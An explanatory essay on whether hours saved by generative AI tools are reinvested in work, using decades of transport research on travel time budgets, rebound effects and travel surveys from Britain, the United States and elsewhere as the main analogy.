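# Do people keep time budgets constant and reinvest the hours that AI saves?

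## What it means for a saved hour to be absorbed or banked

Generative AI tools, which draft text, write code and summarise documents, shorten many of the tasks that people do for pay. What people do with the saved time is a separate question from how much they save. Transport researchers have argued over a similar problem since the 1960s. Roads, cars and trains have made travel much faster, yet the average person still travels for a little over an hour a day, and the usual explanation is that people go farther. If this reflects a general habit of keeping time budgets, meaning that people spend about the same amount of time on an activity even when its speed or cost changes, then the hours that AI saves at work should go back into work.

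Suppose a new road raises a commuter's speed from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour. A 20-kilometre drive that took 30 minutes now takes 24, and the commuter has six more minutes at home each morning. A few years later the commuter moves to a cheaper house 25 kilometres out, and the drive takes 30 minutes again. In *The Myth of Travel Time Saving*, Metz (2008) treats it as normal for travellers to gain some time in the short run and later use it to reach places farther away. Metz notes that evaluations of widened roads do find that vehicles get through faster, but travellers save time over the year only if they keep going to the same places.

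Suppose an analyst writes ten reports a week, spending an hour on each. An AI tool cuts the time per report to 48 minutes, the same speed-up the road gave the commuter. The analyst might write the usual ten and have two hours left over, or a manager might notice that reports take less time and ask for twelve. Timing a single report would show the same twelve-minute saving in either case.

### Naming the category

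A day always has 24 hours, so every saved minute goes back into some activity. Calling that time "reinvested" is therefore informative only if we name the category it went back into.

Saved time is absorbed if the person spends it again within a chosen category of activity, and banked if they spend it outside that category. The absorption share is the absorbed time divided by the total time saved, so it depends on the category chosen. Suppose the analyst spends half an hour of the two saved hours on extra reports and an hour on calls to clients, then leaves half an hour early. The absorption share is 0.25 if the category is reports, 0.75 if it is paid work, and 1 if it is the whole day.

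*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a six-month field experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms, found that workers who used an AI tool built into their office software spent two fewer hours a week on email. Those hours are banked if we count only time spent on email, but it is harder to say whether they are banked if we count all paid work. The same workers also worked less outside regular hours, which suggests they gained some free time, but we can't tell how much from the drop in email alone.

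Household use raises the same difficulty. Stanford (2026) reports that generative AI makes people 76 to 176 per cent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and travel planning, so an hour's chore takes 22 to 34 minutes. According to Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, leisure's share of online time rose by 31 percentage points in households that use ChatGPT, while the share spent on productive tasks fell by 21 points. These figures don't show whether total time online fell, though the shift towards leisure looks like time banked from chores.

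### Where an hour saved at work can go

For an hour saved on one task in a paid job there are five main destinations.

| Where the hour goes | Counted against the same task | Counted against all paid work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better output on the same task | Absorbed | Absorbed | The employer, as output; the worker too if pay depends on results |
| Other tasks in the same job | Banked | Absorbed | The employer, as output; the worker too if the new tasks are more rewarding |
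| On-the-job leisure | Banked | Banked | The worker, as slack inside paid time |
| Shorter hours for the worker at the same pay | Banked | Banked | The worker, as free time |
| Fewer paid hours | Banked | Banked | The employer, as a smaller wage bill |

On-the-job leisure, meaning paid time at work spent on breaks or idling, is hard to classify. The table counts only time spent on tasks as paid work, so it treats an idle half-hour at the desk as banked by the worker. A payroll record would show no change in hours, which would suggest that the job had absorbed all the saved time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) avoided this problem by asking 5,512 Korean workers for both their total weekly hours and the hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. The survey also asked how much each person now produced if their output before AI was 100. Among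 AI users, on-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work. Workers can't use this free time for things away from work, though, such as collecting a child from school.

The last two rows both describe a shorter working week, but they differ in whether the worker loses pay. A salaried worker who goes home two hours early on Friday has gained two hours. An hourly worker whose employer cuts the shift by two hours also gains the time but loses the wages, and may well look for another shift. An employer can also bank hours without changing anyone's schedule, by not replacing a person who leaves. A survey of the remaining staff would then show nobody working less, even though the firm pays for fewer hours.

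### Putting a number on it

The time a task takes is the quantity done divided by the speed. If speed rises by a factor *s* and quantity stays the same, time falls to 1/*s* of its old level, so the most anyone can save without cutting output is 1 − 1/*s* of the original time.

Usually quantity rises as well. Write the rise as *s* to the power *e*, where *e* is the speed elasticity: the percentage by which the quantity done goes up when speed goes up by one per cent. Time spent then becomes *s*^(*e*−1) of its old level. What people have put back is the gap between that and 1/*s*, which gives

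absorption share = (*s*^(*e*−1) − 1/*s*) / (1 − 1/*s*)

For the analyst, *s* is 1.25 and the category is reports. The old week had ten reports in ten hours.

| Speed elasticity *e* | Reports per week | Hours on reports | Absorption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 1.59 |

At an elasticity of 1, the number of reports rises in proportion to the speed of writing them, so the analyst spends the same hours on reports as before. Above 1, the analyst spends more hours on reports than before the tool arrived. The absorption share then exceeds 1, because the analyst puts all the saved time into reports and also takes time from other activities.

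Energy economists call this pattern the rebound effect. When a car or a boiler becomes more efficient, it is cheaper to run, so people use it more and lose some of the expected energy saving. If use grows so much that total energy consumption rises, economists call it backfire. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, describe a parallel rebound effect with respect to time, with faster transport as their leading example. They measure it as the elasticity of the service minus one, which is the exponent in the formula above. Binswanger (2004), in *Time-saving innovations and their impact on energy use*, had already analyzed households and concluded that, if the rebound is strong enough, families may save no time while still buying time-saving devices.

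Road traffic gives a rough idea of realistic values. Goodwin (1996), in *Empirical evidence on induced traffic*, estimated that cutting travel time by one per cent raises traffic by roughly half a per cent at first and by as much as one per cent eventually, a speed elasticity of 0.5 rising towards 1. A British government advisory committee had reached a similar view in 1994. As Metz reports it, drivers might use about half the saved time for more travel at first, and later a high proportion, perhaps all. Goodwin's review cites the committee's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. His elasticity also covers only road traffic, not the rest of a driver's day.

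The formula needs some care with AI because it assumes that output can be counted and that *e* stays the same however large the speed-up. If an analyst uses the saved time to check every figure twice, the report takes as long as before and the tool appears to have saved nothing. The second assumption matters because claimed AI speed-ups are often far larger than 25 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the absorption share is 0.47 for a 25 per cent speed-up but 0.31 for a fivefold one. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns against assuming a constant elasticity for changes that large. Cunningham would prefer to trace how the time given to a task changes at each level of speed.

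Cunningham's own model also illustrates the trouble with categories. It calculates how AI changes the split of a working day between tasks that it speeds up and tasks that it does not. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task is exactly 1, each keeps its old share of the day, which is a time budget at the level of the task. But the model's day has a fixed length, so any time taken from one task must go to another, and the absorption share for paid work as a whole is 1 by assumption. A model like this can be very useful for estimating output, but it cannot show whether people work shorter days.

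### From faster roads to faster reports

The travel time budget is the hypothesis that people aim for a roughly fixed amount of daily travel time, which in these terms means that the speed elasticity of travel is 1. It supports a forecast about AI only if travel time is constant, faster travel causes the extra distance, the same cause operates at work, and AI saves time. If any of these conditions fails, travel is no longer a reason to expect saved hours to go back into work, though they still could for other reasons, such as a manager giving an analyst more to do.

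Average time use can stay constant without people keeping to a budget. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, use "expenditure" for the time people happen to spend on travel and "budget" for a stable amount that people adjust their travel to maintain. After reviewing more than two dozen studies, they concluded that travel time expenditures are not constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level". A national average can stay the same while one person retires and another takes a job farther away, so it is a weak basis for predicting how a particular commuter will use six saved minutes.

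Showing that higher speeds caused people to travel farther is a further step. Incomes rose over the same decades as speeds, and richer people buy cars and larger houses at the edge of town, so they might have travelled farther on the old roads too. Planners also tend to build where traffic is already growing. The argument depends on induced travel, which is travel that happens only because a road or service became faster or larger. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, support this link with their finding that the distance driven in US metropolitan areas rises one for one with interstate highways. However, they measured the amount of road, not its speed, and some of the extra kilometres could come from lorries or new residents rather than from commuters using their saved time to travel farther.

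A driver chooses where to live and shop, within limits, but an employee rarely chooses how many reports the firm wants or when the working day ends. Even workers who do have a choice may not behave like travellers. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can now do ten hours' work in two. The income effect is a reason to stop early, since two hours now earn what ten used to. The substitution effect is a reason to work more, because every further hour pays five times as much. Theory does not determine which effect is stronger. If the programmer did end up back at ten hours, it would be because the two effects offset each other, not because the programmer was keeping to a time budget.

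Last, AI has to save time in the first place. Among workers who had used it in the previous week, Suh and Oh found an average reduction of 3.8 per cent in working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, and roughly half of those users reported almost no change. Asking how long AI's output would have taken by hand can produce much larger figures. Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would otherwise take eight hours. That comparison implies a saving of nearly eight hours a day, but almost nobody spent that long on literature reviews before, so most of those hours were not freed for other work or for leisure.

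## The claim that daily travel time is fixed

The travel time budget began as a claim about time and money together. In 1961 J. C. Tanner, a British road researcher, suggested that daily travel costs people in towns and people in the countryside the same on average, counting both the money they spend and the value of their time. His data were poor. According to Schafer, in *Regularities in Travel Demand*, Tanner left out walking and cycling and estimated travel times from traffic volumes and rough speeds.

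Better data came in 1965 and 1966, when researchers in twelve countries collected time diaries, records of everything a person did on a given day, covering about 30,000 days. John Robinson, Philip Converse and Alexander Szalai reported the travel findings in 1972. Zahavi (1979) reproduces the figures in *The "UMOT" Project*, a report for the American and West German transport ministries. Average travel time ranged from 39 minutes per person per day in West Germany to 90 minutes in Lima. Typical distances to work differed between sites by a factor of fifteen or more, yet people without cars spent only about 6 per cent more time travelling than car owners.

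Robinson and colleagues described the range of travel times as "remarkably narrow" compared with those distances. Chen and Mokhtarian (1999), in *A Review and Discussion of the Literature on Travel Time and Money*, point out that the highest average is still more than twice the lowest. Average sleep in the same diaries varied by only about 22 per cent.

Yacov Zahavi, who studied urban travel for the World Bank, turned this kind of regularity into a theory. *Equilibrium between travel demand system supply and urban structure* (Zahavi 1977) compares surveys of the same American cities at two dates. In Minneapolis–St Paul, car travellers averaged 21.5 kilometres an hour door to door in 1958 and 28.5 in 1970. Their daily travel time hardly changed, from 1.14 hours to 1.13, while their daily distance rose from 24 kilometres to 32. If the higher speed caused the extra distance, the absorption share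 was about 0.96. But incomes also changed between the two surveys, so they can't establish the cause.

By 1979 Zahavi had given up a single number for everyone. Slow travellers spent more time travelling than fast ones, and the average fell towards about 1.1 hours a day as speed rose. For Washington and Minneapolis–St Paul, Zahavi's fitted line implies

hours per day = 1.03 + 2.18 / speed in kilometres an hour

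which gives 1.25 hours at 10 kilometres an hour and 1.14 hours at 20. Someone who doubled their speed in this way could save 37 minutes by going to the same places. On this line they save about 7 minutes and spend the other 30 going farther, so the absorption share is 0.83. At higher speeds it comes closer to 1. The line compares different groups of people, many of them bus passengers at the slow end and drivers at the fast end, so it is only a guess at what one person would do after a speed-up.

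In Bogotá, average daily travel time was well above 1.1 hours in some income groups. Travellers in the poorest households averaged 1.78 hours, and those in the second-highest income group averaged 1.36. The richest group averaged 1.05 hours, but it contained only 11 travellers.

### Per traveller or per person

Zahavi's averages cover only travellers, usually defined as people who made at least one motorised trip on the day of the survey. Leaving out people who stayed at home raises the average. In Marseille, 5,788 of the 6,771 people surveyed made a trip of any kind. Those travellers averaged 1.16 hours, while the average for everyone surveyed was 0.99 hours.

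Zahavi defended counting only travellers by arguing that a time budget must belong to someone who travels. But a person who stays home today may travel tomorrow, and a longer survey would count them as a traveller. Chen and Mokhtarian report that Zahavi also explained the choice by saying that averages were stable per traveller but not per person. They object that, without an independent reason for counting only travellers, this looks like keeping only the results that fit a preconception.

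Later proponents mostly gave travel time per person. Mokhtarian and Chen report that Hupkes (1982) gave an annual total. Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, credited Zahavi with finding that people everywhere travel for about an hour a day, a figure now often called Marchetti's constant. Schafer and Victor (2000), in *The future mobility of the world population*, based a forecast of world travel on 1.1 hours per person a day.

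| Source | Figure as given | Counted per | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | 0.65 to 1.50 hours a day | Person | 39 to 90 |
| Zahavi, 1977 | About 1.1 hours a day | Traveller | 66 |
| Zahavi, 1979 | Just over 1 to 1.5 hours a day in rich countries, up to 2 in some poorer cities | Motorised traveller | 60 to 120 |
| Hupkes | About 430 hours a year | Person | 71 |
| Marchetti | About 1 hour a day | Person | 60 |
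| Schafer and Victor | 1.1 hours a day | Person | 66 |

The 1977 figure of 1.1 hours is per traveller, whereas the same figure in 2000 is per person. The two measures would be equal only if everybody travelled every day. Schafer found a mean of 1.09 hours per person across about 30 surveys, which supports the later figure, but he called the budgets "only broadly stable".

### How Zahavi's model works

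UMOT (Unified Mechanism of Travel) is Zahavi's model of how far households travel and by what means. He started from limits on time and money because he hoped these would change less than the number of trips people made, which was the starting point for most planning models of the time.

1. Income sets the household's daily money budget, M. Zahavi found that households with a car spent roughly 10 to 12 per cent of their income on travel, and households without one 3 to 5 per cent. The number of travellers, with their usual travel times, sets the household's time budget, T.
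2. The household picks the mix of car and public transport that takes it farthest without overrunning either budget. Distance stands in for the jobs, shops and people within reach.
3. The distance it wants to drive determines how many cars it owns.
4. More cars on the same roads change speeds and costs, so the calculation returns to step 2 with the new values and repeats until the results settle.

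If a household uses one mode at speed *v*, its time lasts for a distance of *v* × T. If each kilometre costs *c*, its money lasts for M / *c*. When both budgets run out together the two distances are equal, which gives

M / T = *v* × *c*

The left side is the money the household has for each hour of travel, and the right side is what an hour of travel costs. The household runs out of time first if the left side is larger, and out of money first if the right side is larger.

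In Zahavi's figures for Washington in 1968, a household with an income of $10,000 a year had a daily travel budget of 2.53 hours, for all its travellers combined, and $3.53. That is about $1.40 an hour.

| | Bus | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, door to door | 13 km/h | 26 km/h |
| Cost per kilometre | $0.037 | $0.064 |
| Cost of an hour's travel | $0.48 | $1.66 |
| Distance the time allows | 33 km | 66 km |
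| Distance the money allows | 95 km | 55 km |
| What runs out first | Time | Money |

If the household only took buses, it would use up its time after 33 kilometres and still have $2.31 left. If it only drove, it would run out of money after 55 kilometres with about 25 minutes to spare. By driving 51 kilometres and taking the bus for 7, it uses up both budgets and covers 58 kilometres, more than with either mode alone.

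Zahavi thought the unspent money in the bus case explained why people buy cars, since a household with money left over will look for a faster way to travel. In the Washington data, only money limited travel for households with incomes below about $4,000, who could not regularly afford even the bus. Above about $15,500, only time limited travel, and households would want something faster than a car.

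Zahavi compared the predicted and observed distances and called the fit satisfactory. But this kind of fit can result largely from arithmetic. In the data for the Nuremberg region, Zahavi calculated each group's speed by dividing its distance by its time. Plotting distance against speed then gives a nearly straight line whenever the groups' average times are similar, for whatever reason.

### Cities an hour across

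Marchetti, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, attributed the hour of daily travel to instinct. He argued that people want a large territory, but moving about in the open is tiring and used to be dangerous, so they settled on about an hour of it a day. Someone who walks at 5 kilometres an hour for half an hour out and half an hour back can reach anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of home, an area of about 20 square kilometres.

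Marchetti found that size in several places. Greek villages have about 22 square kilometres of land on average. The walled cities of Rome and Persepolis were no more than 5 kilometres across, and the connected core of Venice, where people still walk, is the same width. Berlin's radius was about 2.5 kilometres in 1800 and grew to about 20 kilometres with horse trams, electric trams, the underground and finally cars. Cars are six or seven times as fast as walking, so people can reach nearly 50 times the area in the same time.

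Some of Marchetti's extrapolations are bold. He imagined a maglev train that would travel from Casablanca to Paris in about 20 minutes, so that a woman could work in Paris and be home to cook dinner. He also thought a city of a billion people would need an average speed of only 150 kilometres an hour.

Marchetti infers how long people travelled from the size of the places they lived in, and no one measured travel times in Persepolis. Most people in a walled city lived closer to the centre than the wall was, and a potter with a workshop at home might have walked very little. The position of the walls could be evidence of an upper limit on how long a trip to the centre people will tolerate, but not of a fixed daily total. A city's size also depends on its population, its wealth and the expense of building walls.

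The Berlin case is partly circular as well. Marchetti takes the radius of 20 kilometres as "pointing to" a mean car speed of 40 kilometres an hour, but that speed follows only if he already assumes the half-hour. At the door-to-door car speeds that Zahavi measured in the two American cities, 19 to 29 kilometres an hour, a half-hour would give a radius of 9 to 14 kilometres.

Marchetti also mentions that prisoners serving life sentences walk for an hour a day, but prisons usually decide how long inmates may spend outdoors. He asserts that the instinct exists but offers no test that could distinguish it from other explanations of a stable average travel time.

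The claim became more sweeping as others repeated it. *Toward Green Mobility* credits Zahavi with the view that people have averaged about an hour of travel a day "since ever", in societies at every level of development, but Zahavi's own tables include city averages of well over an hour and a half.

### Forecasting the world's travel

Schafer and Victor projected travel in 11 world regions up to 2050 by assuming that people spend a steady share of their income and 1.1 hours a day on travel. With a steady share of income going to travel, distance rises nearly in proportion to income. Because daily travel time stays the same, people can cover the extra distance only by going faster.

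Suppose someone travels for 400 hours a year, about 1.1 hours a day, always by car at 50 kilometres an hour, and so covers 20,000 kilometres. If their income doubles and they want to cover 40,000 kilometres in the same 400 hours, they must average 100 kilometres an hour. If flying averages 300 kilometres an hour including time at the airport, they can do this by flying for 80 hours, which covers 24,000 kilometres, and driving for 320 hours, which covers the other 16,000. They would then drive 20 per cent less than before.

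The same logic led Schafer and Victor (1999), in *Global passenger travel*, to forecast that aircraft and high-speed trains would become the dominant mode in every industrialised region. They expected car travel there to decline by 2050 because cars are too slow to cover the growing distances in the time available.

World travel has kept growing since then. *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility* (Schäfer, 2007) puts it at nearly 3.6 trillion passenger-kilometres in 1950 and some 33 trillion in 2000. The OECD's International Transport Forum (ITF, 2019) puts it at 44 trillion in 2015 and projects 122 trillion for 2050. By these figures, travel grew by about 4.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2000 and about 2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015, though the two sources may not count travel in the same way.

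The forecast was right that travel would keep rising, but this is weak evidence for a fixed travel-time budget, because almost any model with growing populations and incomes would predict it. The predicted decline of the car is a better test, but it isn't due until 2050. The ITF expected private vehicles to remain the preferred way to travel worldwide, but that is also a forecast, and it includes poor countries, where Schafer and Victor's prediction does not apply.

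### A stable average and a target

This literature conflates two claims. The weaker claim is that average travel times are similar across places and decades. The stronger one is that people aim for a certain amount of travel time, cutting back when they exceed it and traveling more when they fall short.

The strong claim predicts that someone who aims to travel 70 minutes a day will cut back on other travel if roadworks add 15 minutes to their drive to work, perhaps by shopping closer to home. If a bypass later takes 15 minutes off the drive, they should start going farther. The weak claim predicts nothing about this person. Mokhtarian and Chen suggest that a model of the strong claim would need a penalty that grows as someone's daily travel time moves away from the amount they want, and they note that it would be hard to get people to state that amount.

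Zahavi moved from predictable averages to budgets largely by definition. The UMOT report treats average travel times as budgets if they are predictable and the pattern holds across cities and over time. These budgets can then serve as limits on behaviour. The "traveler" who has such a budget represents a social group, not an identifiable person. Real travellers' times varied widely within groups, with a standard deviation of about 60 per cent of the mean, or some 40 minutes around an average of 66.

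In Zahavi's report, the closest thing to a test of the strong claim is a study of Providence, Rhode Island, where a major expressway opened between surveys in 1961 and 1971. The study compared households inside and outside the road's corridor and found that the road had increased the distance people drove but not the time they spent driving. This is what a fixed time budget predicts, and the comparison group makes it stronger evidence than the surveys of Washington and Minneapolis–St Paul. But the driving times came from a traffic model, and the results are again averages for groups of households.

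Records that follow the same people, or at least the same cars, make it easier to see whether individuals compensate for a long day of travel. Phil Goodwin tracked 43 cars in Oxford for a week. The standard deviation of driving time was 1.1 times the mean for a single day and 0.6 times the mean for the full week. Some narrowing is inevitable because long and short days partly cancel out. If all the cars were alike and each day were independent of the next, the figure for the week would be about 0.4, and it would be lower if drivers made up for long days with short ones. Since it was 0.6, some cars must have been driven for longer than others throughout the week. Their drivers may have had time budgets of different sizes, or no time budgets at all.

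## How well the claim holds across places, people and decades

Large surveys can show whether average travel times are similar across places and decades, but not whether anyone aims for a particular amount. Robinson and colleagues compared countries at a single moment, which makes it hard to separate the effect of speed from other differences between the countries. Mokhtarian and Chen also collected studies that measured travel in the same place years apart, which is a better test.

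| Place | Years | Average daily travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto–Osaka–Kobe | 1970 to 2000 | Rose |
| Three of France's four largest urban areas | 1976/77 to 1995/98 | Rose |
| Washington, DC area | 1968 to 1988 | Rose |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1965 to 1981 | Rose from 52 to 64 minutes |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1981 to 1990 | Fell to 62 minutes |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 1970 to 1990 | Hardly changed |
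| Sweden | 1978 to 1991 | Stayed at about 80 minutes |
| United States | 1954 to 1990 | Hardly changed |

The two national averages held steady, while most of the city averages changed. Mokhtarian and Chen suspect that changes in individual cities can be missed in a national average. Kitamura and colleagues, who studied the Japanese cities, concluded that the general rule was "not constancy, but expansion".

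A rising average travel time is evidence against a fixed budget, but it doesn't suggest that faster travel frees up time. If trains and roads around Osaka got faster and people still spent longer travelling, they used all the time they could have saved, and more, for extra travel. Only a falling average would suggest that they kept some of that time for other things.

Minneapolis–St Paul was the best case for constant travel times, since Zahavi had found them stable there up to 1970 and Barnes and Davis (2001) found the same up to 1990. But Levinson (2026) recovered the original 1970 survey records for *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023* and found that adults who worked on the survey day travelled for an average of 70.5 minutes in 1970, 84.0 in 1990 and 90.7 in 2019. Between 1970 and 1990 the average also rose among employed people on a day off and among people without jobs,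 so a change in the number of workers can't explain the increase.

Levinson's figures cover only people aged 18 to 65 in seven counties and exclude days with any trip longer than two hours. Interviewers visited households in 1970, whereas many people in 2019 used a smartphone app, so comparing 1970 with 1990 is more reliable than comparing either with 2019. Even so, a rise of 19 per cent in twenty years is hard to reconcile with "hardly changed".

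### Who spends longer travelling

Employment makes the most consistent difference to travel time in the studies that Mokhtarian and Chen reviewed. People with jobs nearly always travel for longer than people without them. When Prendergast and Williams (1981) divided people by sex and employment, men in full-time work travelled on average about three times as much as retired women.

Most studies found that men travel for longer than women, but Lu and Pas (1999) found the opposite. They suggested that older surveys had missed many short trips and walks, which women may make more often. If so, part of the gap in the older surveys came from undercounting women's travel.

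Income has no consistent effect on travel time. Richer people travelled for longer in Salvador, Brazil, and for less time in Bogotá and Santiago, while in Singapore income made no significant difference. A higher income might shorten travel time by letting someone replace a slow bus with a car, or lengthen it by paying for more outings.

The effect of density is also unclear. In one British study, Londoners spent an average of 68 minutes a day travelling, compared with 56 to 60 minutes in the rest of the country. In Minneapolis–St Paul, however, travellers in the central city averaged 68 minutes, while those in the outlying rural areas averaged 80.

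These differences mean that a population's average can change even if nobody's habits do. If a town's workers retire and nobody replaces them, average travel time will probably fall, whatever happens to the roads.

### How a survey can create or hide a trend

Suppose that 80 of a town's 100 residents travel on the survey day, for 75 minutes each, and the other 20 stay at home. The average is 75 minutes per traveller and 60 minutes per person. Ten of the travellers then start working from home and stop going out, while the other 70 travel as before. The average per traveller is still 75 minutes, but the average per person has fallen by an eighth, to 52.5 minutes, so someone who looked only at travellers would miss the change.

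Something similar has happened in the United States. *Emerging Travel Behavior Insights From 2024 National Surveys and Count Data* (Polzin, Batur and Pendyala, 2025) gives the average travel time per person aged 15 and over, and the share of people who left home on the survey day. Dividing the average by the share gives the time per traveller.

| Year | Minutes per person | Share who travelled | Minutes per traveller |
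|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 75.3 | 86.5% | 87 |
| 2019 | 69.4 | 81.4% | 85 |
| 2020 | 48.4 | 68.2% | 71 |
| 2024 | 61.0 | 75.6% | 81 |

From 2003 to 2019, travel time fell by 8 per cent per person but by only 2 per cent per traveller. The same survey could therefore be cited for or against a constant travel time budget, depending on which figure is used.

Leaving walking out of a travel survey can create a false trend. Suppose someone walks for 20 minutes a day and drives for 40, then buys a second car and drives for 60. Their total hasn't changed, but a survey of motorised travel would show a 50 per cent rise. This matters a good deal for older data, because walking took up some 30 to 40 per cent of travel time in Britain in the 1970s. The 1968 survey of the Washington area left out walking and cycling, which could account for some or all of the increase there.

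People also forget short trips. In a trip diary, they list each journey and can easily leave out a two-minute drive to the shop. In an activity diary, they record what they did during the day, and researchers work out the travel from the gaps. This captures more short trips, especially those unrelated to work. Schafer has pointed out that surveys recorded more travel as they improved over several decades, which is hard to separate from a real increase. Activity diaries can overstate travel time, though. Someone who arrives ten minutes early for a meeting may write down only its official starting time, and the wait then counts as travel.

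The survey method can also affect measured travel time. Sweden's average fell from about 80 minutes in 1991 to 74 in 1994 and 69 in 1995. Mokhtarian and Chen attributed this partly to faster modes of travel and partly to a switch from face-to-face interviews to telephone calls, which missed some trips. A real fall due to faster travel would be evidence that people don't spend all the time they save on more travel, but the averages alone don't show how much of the fall came from missed trips.

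### Rising in the Netherlands, rising and then falling in America

Dutch travel time also seems to have increased, according to van Wee, Rietveld and Meurs (2006), in *Is average daily travel time expenditure constant?* They used a yearly national travel survey that began in 1978 and a national time-use survey, which gave different figures for the size of the increase. The travel survey's design also changed over time, so it is more certain that travel time rose than by how much.

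Van Wee and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made extra trips more worthwhile, and that the benefits grew faster than the drawbacks. More comfortable cars and the chance to work on a train may also have encouraged travel. If people can do something useful while they travel, they lose less from each hour of it and may well accept more.

*Two Minutes per Person per Day Each Year* (Toole-Holt, Polzin and Pendyala, 2005) found that average daily travel time in the United States rose by 1.9 minutes a year between 1983 and 2001. That adds up to about 34 minutes, roughly half of the supposed daily travel-time budget. Travel time rose in every group studied, by age, income, sex and household type, so a changing population can't fully explain the increase. Better recording of short trips may explain some of it, but probably not all of it.

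The American Time Use Survey, which started in 2003, shows the opposite trend. *Going Nowhere Fast*, an analysis of its data, found that personal travel time fell consistently from 2003 to 2019 and suggested that people were doing fewer things outside the home. The fall had reached about six minutes a day before the pandemic (see the table above). The two surveys measure travel differently, so it would be a mistake to join them into one series, but neither shows a constant average.

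The pandemic then cut American travel time by 21 minutes in one year, and by 2024 people had regained 12.6 of them. *Going Nowhere Faster* (Morris, Speroni and Taylor, 2025) uses 34,000 responses from 2019 and from 2021 to 2023, and describes much activity as having moved into the home. Four years was long enough for people to find other places to go, yet they still travelled over eight minutes less than the 69 minutes they did in 2019. If they were aiming for those 69 minutes, they either fell short or changed their target.

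The fall was much larger among workers in Minneapolis–St Paul. Levinson found that their average dropped from 90.7 minutes in 2019 to 54.4 in 2023, while the share of employed adults who did some work from home on the survey day rose from 28 to 55 per cent.

### Sixty years of British travel

Britain has the longest consistent series. Its National Travel Survey began in 1965. Participants keep a seven-day diary, which captures weekly habits that a one-day survey would miss. The 1965 figures cover Great Britain, and the later ones cover England.

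| Year | Hours per person | Miles per person | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 349 | 3,665 | 57 |
| 2002 | 386 | 7,184 | 63 |
| 2014 | 361 | 6,488 | 59 |
| 2019 | 370 | 6,500 | 61 |
| 2022 | 324 | 5,373 | 53 |
| 2023 | 353 | 5,974 | 58 |
| 2024 | 362 | 6,082 | 59 |
| 2025 | 342 | 5,605 | 56 |

Average travel time was within about four minutes of an hour a day in every year in the table except 2022, when travel was still recovering from the pandemic. These figures are far steadier than the American ones. Between 1995/97 and 2010, the number of trips in Great Britain fell by 12 per cent, but the average trip took 12 per cent longer, so total travel time barely changed, going from 369 hours a year to 367.

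The total stayed steady despite large shifts between groups. In 1965 half of men but 10 per cent of women had a driving licence, and by 2014 the share of women had risen to 67 per cent. Women and older people account for most of the growth in distance travelled between those years, while young men went slightly less far in 2014 than in 1965.

Travel time recovered gradually after the pandemic. In the National Travel Survey for 2022, people spent 46 fewer hours a year travelling than in 2019. The gap was 17 hours in the National Travel Survey for 2023 and 8 hours, or 2 per cent, by 2024, when distance travelled was still 6 per cent below its 2019 level.

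The drop in 2025 is probably not real. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026) warns that a new digital diary, which 74 per cent of households used, seems to have missed some short walks and car trips. Perera, Crowley and Cornick (2026), in *National Travel Survey 2025*, note that separate statistics on road traffic, buses and trains show no matching decline. They compared 29,336 adults from the two years and traced about a third of the missing trips to people filling in the diary for someone else in the household, which leaves about 65 per cent of the drop unexplained.

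The recorded total fell by 20 hours in the year the diary changed, whereas it had risen by only 12 hours between 1965 and 2014. The 1965 figure is partly an estimate, because that survey left out walks of less than a mile, which statisticians added later. So the British data can rule out a large change in travel time, but not a small one.

### Forty-three countries

*Global Human Day* (2023), which combined time-use and labour surveys from around the world, lists transport among the activities whose time does not vary consistently between countries. Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues used the same data to test the travel time budget in 43 countries with a combined population of 4.4 billion (*Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption*, 2025). The surveys date from 2000 to 2019.

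Personal travel averaged 1.11 hours a day, with a standard deviation between countries of 0.20 hours. Adding the working time of drivers, pilots and others who travel for pay brought the average to 1.27 hours. Total travel time ranged from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea. That ratio, about 2.3, is almost the same as the ratio between the highest and lowest averages in the 1960s diaries.

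Average income explained only about 4 per cent of the variation, and the trend was not statistically significant. Hunter-Batal and colleagues contrast this with farming, which takes about an hour and a half per person a day in poor countries and a couple of minutes in the richest. People clearly did not keep their farming hours constant when they got farm machinery.

This is good evidence that people in rich countries don't travel for much less time than people in poor ones. It is only indirect evidence about the effect of speed, because it uses income as a proxy for faster transport, and richer countries differ in many other ways. Hunter-Batal and colleagues describe a central tendency, not a constant budget. They attribute it to people tiring of long journeys but also wanting to get out of the house.

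Mobile phones and GPS devices can measure travel time without relying on people's memory. Hunter-Batal and colleagues cite Kung and colleagues (2014) and Gallotti and colleagues (2015) among the evidence that average travel time varies with factors such as urbanisation and congestion. They also note that people may slightly overstate their travel time in surveys compared with GPS records.

### Small changes in time, large changes in distance

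Defenders of the travel time budget can accept most of these variations and reply that they are small compared with the gains in speed. Metz relies on the British series for this reason, and Hoffmann (2023), in *Travel time gains VS time constancy*, concludes that total travel time has stayed largely constant for decades despite heavy investment in transport. If people kept their travel time fixed, the distance they travel would change by the same percentage as their average speed.

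| Period | Change in time | Change in distance | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 to 2014 | +3% | +77% | +71% |
| 2002 to 2014 | −6% | −10% | −3% |
| 2019 to 2024 | −2% | −6% | −4% |

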